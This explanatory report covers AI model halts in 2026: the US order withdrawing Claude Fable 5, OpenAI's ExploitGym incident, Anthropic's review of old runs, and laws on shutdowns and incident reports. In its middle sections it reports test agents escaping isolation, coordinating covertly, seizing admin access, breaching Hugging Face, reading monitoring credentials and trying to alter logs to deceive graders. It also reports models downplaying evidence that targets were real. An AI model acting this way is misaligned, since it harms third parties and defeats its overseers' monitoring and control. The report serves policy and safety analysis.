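On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer without warning, three days after releasing them. A letter from the US Commerce Department prompted the withdrawal. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defence against cyberattacks. Most customers went without Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

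### The order

The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, says it formally required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

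Anthropic cut off all users because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have intended this. According to a reporter's post copied in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

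### How customers found out

Most of the notices include a time. IsDown, a service that tracks companies' status pages, has copies of two in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The others are in *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026) by APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), which reproduces a notice from the web hosting company Netlify.

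| Eastern time | Who published the notice | What customers could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 8:50 pm | Anthropic | It had suspended access to both models, with a link to its statement |
| Friday, 9:26 pm | Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business | Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| Friday, 10:25 pm | APIYI | It had paused Fable 5 because Anthropic and Amazon had |
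| Saturday, 4:25 am | Netlify | Requests to Fable 5 were failing because Anthropic had suspended it |

Direct customers could therefore read an explanation about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. Netlify's customers waited another seven and a half hours for theirs, and their requests may have been failing for much of that time. Anthropic's incident page, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, offered email and text alerts only to people who signed up for them.

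GitHub (2026) notified users of Copilot, a programming assistant that offers models from several companies, in an editor's note dated 12 June. It added the note to the blog post that had announced Fable 5 three days earlier, where a developer in the middle of a task was unlikely to look. Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, but neither seems to have published a comparable notice.

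The notices also differed in what they told customers about the reason for the suspension and its likely duration. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* cites the government's directive and says that Vercel did not know "if or when" access would return. That was useful, because a customer who expects a short outage may just wait. LLM Gateway, which routes requests to models from many providers, attributed its suspension of Fable 5 to "a usage-policy matter" with Anthropic in an undated notice. If that notice concerns the June withdrawal, customers could have wrongly concluded that somebody had broken Anthropic's rules.

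### Error messages

An agent's program usually cannot act on a blog post, so it must rely on the reply to its latest request. Some of those replies were misleading. Customers who called Fable 5 through APIYI received error 500, a general code for a server fault, with the advice "Try your request again," although retrying would not have worked. LLM Gateway returned error 410, the standard web code for something that is gone, with a message that it had deactivated the model.

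These codes often determine what a program does next. A developer guide on DEV Community, published the day after the withdrawal, recommended retrying after error 500 but not when an error identifies a model as suspended or unavailable. A program with those rules would have stopped immediately at LLM Gateway but kept retrying at APIYI. Repeating a request to a model is harmless in itself, unlike repeating a payment, but the agent's work stays unfinished while the program retries, and a seat or delivery slot it has reserved may expire.

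### Runs cut off in the middle

GitHub described Fable 5 as a model for long, autonomous programming and office tasks, so the withdrawal very probably interrupted some agents mid-task. However, there appear to be no detailed first-hand accounts of an interrupted run.

The closest thing to a report of an interrupted job is a lawsuit that Legion filed against the US government on 23 June. Legion is a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its complaint that it "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously". Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion has good reason to stress the harm because it is suing over it, and the quoted passages describe losing a tool, not a particular job left half done.

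The shortage of accounts is weak evidence that little went wrong. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, which limited how much depended on it, and the cut-off came on a Friday evening in the United States. But nobody had a duty to count interrupted runs, and users may not have noticed an interruption if their program switched to another model.

Switching models also affected which records existed. In GitHub Copilot, Anthropic kept Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, but the other Claude models ran under an agreement to retain nothing. If a developer finished an interrupted task with an older Claude model, Anthropic would have held a copy of only the first part and deleted it by about 12 July.

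### Fallbacks and continuity advice

Anthropic's other models kept working, and several intermediaries directed customers to them, particularly to Claude Opus 4.8. Some customers could have switched automatically, because six days before the withdrawal Anthropic had added a setting to Claude Code that tries up to three substitutes when the main model is unavailable, according to jc-aiwiki's *What's new 2026 W25* (2026).

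An automatic fallback keeps a run going, but the user may not notice that a less capable model has taken over halfway. The DEV Community guide therefore recommends recording which model the program requested, which one answered, and whether a fallback occurred. This adds three short fields to a log and would help explain why the second half of a task was worse than the first.

Older Claude models were not a fully independent backup. IsDown's status history lists errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 pm that Friday, 73 minutes after the suspension notice. Customers switching from Fable 5 may have overloaded it, but it had also had errors earlier that week, so the timing could be a coincidence. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) describes a fault on 23 June that affected several Claude models at once, along with Anthropic's website and programming tools. A customer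 whose only backup for one Claude model was another could have lost both that day.

Law firms and analysts soon offered advice. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, from the law firm Steptoe, tells readers not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that a model's availability now depends on US national security policy as well as the service contract. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but they would not have helped Legion's Canadian developers.

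### How access returned

Access to Mythos 5 returned first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it without a licence to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". An approved organisation could therefore lose access again as suddenly as before.

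The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The same day, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. This gave customers a day's notice of the restart, though they had received no notice of the shutdown. Anthropic gave no date for the cloud platforms but said it would restore access there "as quickly as possible". GitHub restored Fable 5 in Copilot on 1 July, according to a copy of its post at traeai (2026).

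Status pages could have misled customers about when Fable 5 returned. Netlify marked its incident "resolved" on 15 June, 16 days before the model came back. Netlify may have meant that it had nothing more to do, but a program reading that status could have started sending work to the model while it was still unavailable. Testing the model directly was safer. *Claude Fable 5 Status*, from AI Pulse by thinkBOLD, did this every five minutes and published the latest result.

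The restored Fable 5 also came with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block harmless programming requests more often than before. An agent resuming a task from June might therefore have failed at a step that used to work. Each time the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Some intermediaries gave customers' software less notice than this when the whole model was withdrawn.

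### Two accounts of the reason

The dispute concerned a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found for Fable 5. The government did not officially explain the order, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, gave its side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, which he linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

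Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. On 12 June it said that the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so outsiders with access to the report could repeat them.

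This disagreement also bears on whether Anthropic could have warned its customers. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic knew before the letter arrived that it might have to withdraw Fable 5, and could have told customers to prepare a fallback. Anthropic's statement does not give the date the government first raised the problem. Such a warning could have alerted attackers to an unfixed jailbreak, but a general reminder to have a second model ready would have revealed very little.

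### The legal basis

The government did not publish the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed its existence, and its contents emerged through people who had seen it. One of them, Bullock, described the order on 16 June as mostly "legalese" (*BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*, 2026).

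Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Whether this law covers the use of an AI model depends on what exactly Anthropic would be exporting:

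- The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are the clearest case. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and leave ordinary users alone.
- Some of the model's answers might qualify, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks.
- Remote use of the model is the most doubtful case. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

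Rozenshtein argues that if Commerce relied on dangerous answers, it could justify banning all foreign use only by showing that Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate, which is the point in dispute.

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They understood that the order rested on a rule about military intelligence uses. They asked when the government had first raised its concerns with Anthropic, whether it had requested a voluntary pause, what evidence it had, who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria. Customers planning for the following weeks needed the last two answers most. Commerce had still not publicly explained the controls when it lifted them, Zafar reported on 1 July (*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable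 Access*, 2026).

### How good the notice was

Anthropic's statement was informative for a text written within hours. It named the two models, confirmed that the others still worked, identified who had ordered the stop, and gave the company's best understanding of why. But most of it defended Fable 5's safeguards and criticised the order. It did not say when access ended or how to handle unfinished work, and a deployer investigating a half-completed purchase would have needed both.

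A grace period for runs in progress would have helped more, but the order did not allow one. If the government believed that attackers could use Fable 5 as a weapon, it had a reason to refuse even an hour. A clear error code would not have delayed the withdrawal. Anthropic and the cloud platforms could agree on a code that means "the provider has withdrawn this model", and intermediaries could pass it on unchanged, so that programs would stop retrying and alert a person.

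No published rule specified what Anthropic or the intermediaries had to tell users, although one bill would require notice to users after a shutdown order. The June order was formally an export licence requirement. A notification duty limited to express government shutdown orders could therefore miss a case in which a company has to shut down a model to comply.

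## OpenAI's paused and resumed evaluations, June to September 2026

OpenAI's staff had to decide for themselves whether to stop a test in which AI agents were behaving suspiciously, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 that same summer because of a government order. OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June, interrupted its tests in early July, and shut this one down from 19 July. By then the agents had broken into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives dates, and often times, for these decisions, but it is the company's own account of its conduct.

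The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards to find the limit of what its models could do, and meant to keep the agents off the internet. They could install software packages from Artifactory, a store that OpenAI hosted internally. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used Artifactory to leave messages for each other.

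### The alert of 27 June

An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

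The monitor had worked, and the responders had found the right run. OpenAI has not explained the advice. Perhaps the hacking seemed normal because the run was a test of hacking.

A duty to record or announce every stop would have produced nothing that day, because there was no stop. A record of the decision to continue would have been more useful, including who made the decision, what they knew, and what new finding should make them reconsider. The next responders could have started from it.

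### The shutdown of 5 July

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it fail late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was online early the next morning, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

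Preserving the storage was good practice because the rebuild cleared the message board. But the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, so they dealt with the compromised service and not the agents that had compromised it. OpenAI blocked the weakness the agents had used, removed a shared password from new work, and restarted the tests.

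By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. They had a new message board that afternoon, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or what that person checked. A rule requiring someone to explain the agents' behaviour before a restart would probably have delayed this one, because the explanation would have had to cover the earlier message board.

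### The slow stop of 19 July

The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, though an agent that had them might be able to.

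Stopping the runs was only the beginning:

- On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting at all, and responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.
- By 23 July staff had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down.
- On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic and which staff had missed.

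A halt notice sent on 23 July would therefore have been wrong for six days. A company that runs many versions of a model needs a complete list of them before it can truthfully say it has stopped them all.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face had detected the break-in and expelled the agents without knowing whose they were. It reported the incident to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure*.

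| Date | Who told whom | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI to JFrog, which develops Artifactory | A weakness in the software |
| 16 July | Hugging Face to the public | An AI agent had broken in, and users should replace their access keys |
| 17 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face, as a customer | A question about whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face | OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation |
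| 21 July | OpenAI to the public | Its models were responsible |

The message of 20 July revealed the connection. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI wanted help revoking the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. Hugging Face also recognised the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

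OpenAI's question of 17 July suggests how much a company can miss when its teams do not share what they know. By then, some of its staff knew that agents had reached the internet in May, and others had discovered in early July that agents had taken over an internal service. Someone who knew both facts might have asked Hugging Face whether the attacker could be one of OpenAI's own agents.

OpenAI issued its public statement on 21 July, one day after it had made the connection. The statement did not mention the alert of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. Early notices often need updates, as a reactor operator's first call does, and OpenAI (2026) updated this one a week later. It clarified that the "pre-release model" in the statement was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and promised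 to keep notifying the services' owners directly.

### Rebuilding the break-in from logs

Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company grouped into roughly 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face worked in three steps:

1. The agents had directed much of the attack from a machine hosted by another cloud company. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that machine.
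2. It worked out which commands the agents had run, and used an AI model to decode most of the instructions they had encrypted.
3. It matched these commands with its own platform's records of what had happened at the same times.

The third step checks an agent's log against a record that the agent did not write. Even so, the total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Most of those actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so a log that listed attempts without their results would have made the damage look much greater than it was.

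There were too many entries to read by hand. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

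Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. Providers could also approve investigators in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access after the incident.

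Hugging Face also had an escalation problem. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend. According to noze, the systems raised alerts during the attack but rated their severity too low, so nobody connected them in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### What OpenAI promised to change

The most important change is that staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot dismiss one of the most severe alerts as false within 30 minutes. On 27 June, before this rule, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

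If the alert on 19 July had counted as severe and reached someone at once, the 30-minute limit would have required a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and on tools that let responders halt every test of a given type across the company.

OpenAI will use a severity scale to determine which behaviour staff must escalate. One example is unauthorised coordination between agents, so a message board like the one found in June should qualify even if the agents have not yet damaged anything. OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response.

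OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover the tests in this incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the monitoring is now compulsory for all training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of such behaviour. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

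In the plan, OpenAI promises more sensors and a common monitoring standard across its research systems, but does not specify how long it will keep logs, how it will protect them from tampering, or what staff must record when they stop a run or let it continue. Protection matters because the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI found no case in which these attempts changed the logs that its graders and monitors see.

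OpenAI will define who may pause work, who may approve a restart and who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". It has not published the names of these roles, the conditions for a restart or a deadline for the notices. In practice, it became much more cautious about restarts than it had been on 7 July. It reviewed each type of work separately and did not automatically allow even lower-risk cybersecurity tests to resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards.

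### The letter to Congress

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information, including logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). OpenAI had already said its eventual goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that the decision to shut a system down still depends on people, and that a bill to let the government order such shutdowns was in committee.

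An automatic shutdown would remove the delay seen on 19 July, but it would not notify anyone outside the company. OpenAI's public plans do not include an automatic halt notice.

OpenAI did not send the logs. In his reply of 2 September, Casar (2026) called OpenAI's response "insufficient" and listed questions it had left unanswered, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, how many times in the past year a model had acted outside its limits, how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone, and whether it had informed any government agency. The answers to the first three are counts, which a company could produce quickly if it recorded every such event in a standard form.

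The full logs probably contain Hugging Face's private data and working instructions for attacks, which are good reasons not to publish them. OpenAI could instead give them to trusted investigators, and it did so in part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covered 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the first message board in May and the halt on 19 July. It concentrated on what the agents did rather than how OpenAI's staff responded.

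On 4 August, state attorneys general asked OpenAI for all materials about its "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Those materials should include any record of why staff let the run continue in June.

### Anthropic's search through old runs

OpenAI's public statement led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day, after finding signs that Claude models might have reached the internet. On 24 July, it confirmed that at least one model had entered a real company's systems. Anthropic had the advantage of OpenAI's experience, but its decision to stop before it had that confirmation is still a good example of a precautionary halt.

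Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs. In three incidents, models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and the company that supplied the test had mistakenly left a connection open.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic's fourth incident |
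|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 2026 | April 2026 onwards | January 2026 |
| How the company found it | Security alert, then matching credentials | Search of old runs | Further search in August |
| Whether the victim had noticed | Yes | No, in the two cases where Anthropic reached the victim | Not disclosed |
| When the company told the victim | 20 July | 27 July, with one still to be reached | By 9 September |
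| When the company told the public | 21 July | 30 July | 9 September |

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on a Friday and contacted the victims the following Monday. The earliest victims had already gone about three months without a warning, though even a weekend's delay matters if an attacker still has access. Anthropic had the records throughout, but it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of them, and nobody had noticed the incidents.

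Anthropic initially missed the fourth incident because the AI agent it used to find runs that might have had internet access overlooked some of them. Staff discovered the omission while collecting records for an independent review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages. The first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million records for Claude to read in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

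Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July it had mainly blamed the faulty set-up, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had played down strong evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on that reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the run in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public site. The monitor raised no alarm because it classified the setting as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. A separate monitor that can block actions as they happen did catch the upload.

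Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that if a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, that second monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The alert goes only to Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic resumed its internal cybersecurity tests once the monitor and stronger isolation were in place, and tests by outside partners resumed under new practices. Under these practices, partners should check before every test that the environment is sealed, and their monitors should end any run that goes outside its permitted scope. Some of the riskier training tasks stayed paused until a person could review them.

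Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for too long. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, this change requires better grounds for continuing after a warning.

### Incidents that companies do not announce

In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also left around 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki about software. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode and said it would publish, within weeks, a framework for reporting such incidents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was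 "past time" to define when and how to share them.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that a voluntary framework would not go far enough and that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events. The wiki episode supports his first point, since the public learned of it only because a website had kept its own records and somebody looked at them.

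### Agents that could not stop themselves

Some of the agents had no good way to end an impossible task. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

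OpenAI now rewards models in training for identifying a broken task and then asking for help or stopping safely. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution. Neither measure is enough if the software around the model doesn't act on a request to stop. An agent's attempt to abort should end the run, or at least pause it, and alert a person. Failed attempts are also worth logging because they may be the earliest sign that the agent is about to look for another way out of the run.

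## American and British laws and bills, 2024 to December 2026

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report dangerous incidents. Neither law requires a developer to tell its users that it has halted a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in July 2026, would require developers to tell users about halts that the US government orders, but Congress has not passed the bill.

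### Early plans for switching a model off

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer could do if a model proved dangerous after release. The mildest measures restrict particular users or limit how often they can send requests. Stronger ones disable a feature or ban a type of use, and the last resort is to shut the model down. The paper advises developers to get customers' agreement to these measures in advance. None of the measures works on a model people have already downloaded, because the developer no longer controls access to it.

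California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training, the model and any modified versions under its control. The developer would also have had to consider the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure, and to describe in a safety plan when it would order a shutdown. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

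SB 1047 acknowledged that a shutdown can itself cause harm. But it did not require developers to warn the power companies or hospitals that a shutdown might affect, which are the organisations that could prepare a backup. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

### State laws on incident reports

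A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no requirement for a shutdown capability but kept incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check what they claim. The law has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "critical safety incident" as one of these:

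- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

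The report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description in plain language and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include whether or when the developer stopped the model, or whom the developer told. The public cannot request the reports, but the office will publish an annual summary without names from 2027.

If a model resists shutdown by pretending to have stopped, that counts as deception under SB 53, and the developer must report it if the catastrophic risk is high enough. When a model openly keeps working, the developer must report it only if somebody is hurt.

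New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar trigger but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, like the New York law, follows California's model. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor may learn more from a company's records of halts than from its incident reports, because the records would include successful halts.

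### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

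The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Most travel companies and hospitals that use AI agents would therefore have no duties under the bill. DHS would have to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

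A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, DHS must consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that recalls the 2023 paper. The possible steps include slowing the model, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. DHS must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because DHS only has to consider these points, the final rules could leave out the backup.

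### After a shutdown order

DHS could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident and triggers further duties.

| Step | What the bill requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | The company keeps the model's weights and telemetry | What counts as telemetry, and how long to keep it |
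| Notify users | The company tells each operator or user, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them | A fixed deadline |
| Confirm | The company tells DHS that it has carried out the order | A fixed deadline |
| Audit | DHS verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review | When the audit must finish |
| Report to Congress | DHS explains its finding, the actions it ordered and which company it ordered to act | When the report is due, and whether to publish it |
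| Appeal | The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider and 60 days to go to court | Nothing about timing: DHS has five days to answer, and silence means no |

The order stays in force while DHS considers an appeal. The bill does not specify how an order ends, what a company must show before restarting the model, or whether users must be told that the model is running again. Perez found the same gap in most existing laws.

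The preservation duty is valuable because investigators could rerun a model whose weights still exist, but it binds only the company that receives the order. Telemetry usually means data a system sends back about its own operation, so it would probably include the model's requests and answers. The best evidence of what an agent did to the outside world is often in the deployer's records of the agent's tools, which the deployer could delete the next day. Requiring the halt notice to ask deployers to keep their logs would preserve much of this evidence with little extra work.

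The bill's audit addresses the risk that a company wrongly confirms a shutdown. In July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down a whole family of models, but they had missed one version. An inspector acting under the bill might have found it sooner.

### The notice to users

The notice clause is the closest any American bill described here comes to a halt notice. The order triggers the notice even if no one was harmed, and the notice covers both the stop and how it affects the recipient. A travel company could learn from the notice that its booking agent will stop working and that it should check for unfinished bookings.

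The company must send the notice "as soon as practicable". Anthropic took three and a half hours to explain the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, and some intermediaries took longer, but all of these delays might satisfy the bill. A one-hour limit on sending an automatic message, with details to follow, would be more useful to someone whose agent has stopped between a payment and a delivery.

The bill does not define "operator" or "user" either. An AI company knows its direct customers but may not know who buys its model through a cloud platform or a reseller. The words "to the extent practicable" probably excuse it from identifying those buyers, and the bill does not require intermediaries to pass the notice on. The traveller waiting for a ticket is even further removed from the company and may not count as a user.

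A company that ignored the notice clause could be fined up to $20 million a day. The same maximum applies to violating any of the provisions on emergency orders, which include the duties to preserve evidence and notify users. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day. But a minor violation does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that notified its users a week late could argue that the delay was minor, though the argument would be weak if customers had lost money in the meantime.

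### Incident reports and failed stops

The bill also requires DHS to make a rule on incident reports. A company would have 15 days to report after it became aware of any of these:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
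- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Unlike SB 53, this list requires a failed stop to be reported even if nobody is hurt and the model deceives nobody. The wording does not require the AI itself to interfere, so an employee who blocked a shutdown might also trigger a report. A successful stop does not have to be reported unless the behaviour that led to it is on the list. A company that switches off a model on its own initiative also has no duty under the bill to notify users, because that duty begins with a government order.

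The clause is harder to apply to small failures. Joshi's agent software, which let an aborted command keep running, could be said to have interfered with a stop, but an instruction to end one command is hardly an instruction to "shut down" an AI system. If DHS read the clause broadly, it would receive a report for every bug of this kind.

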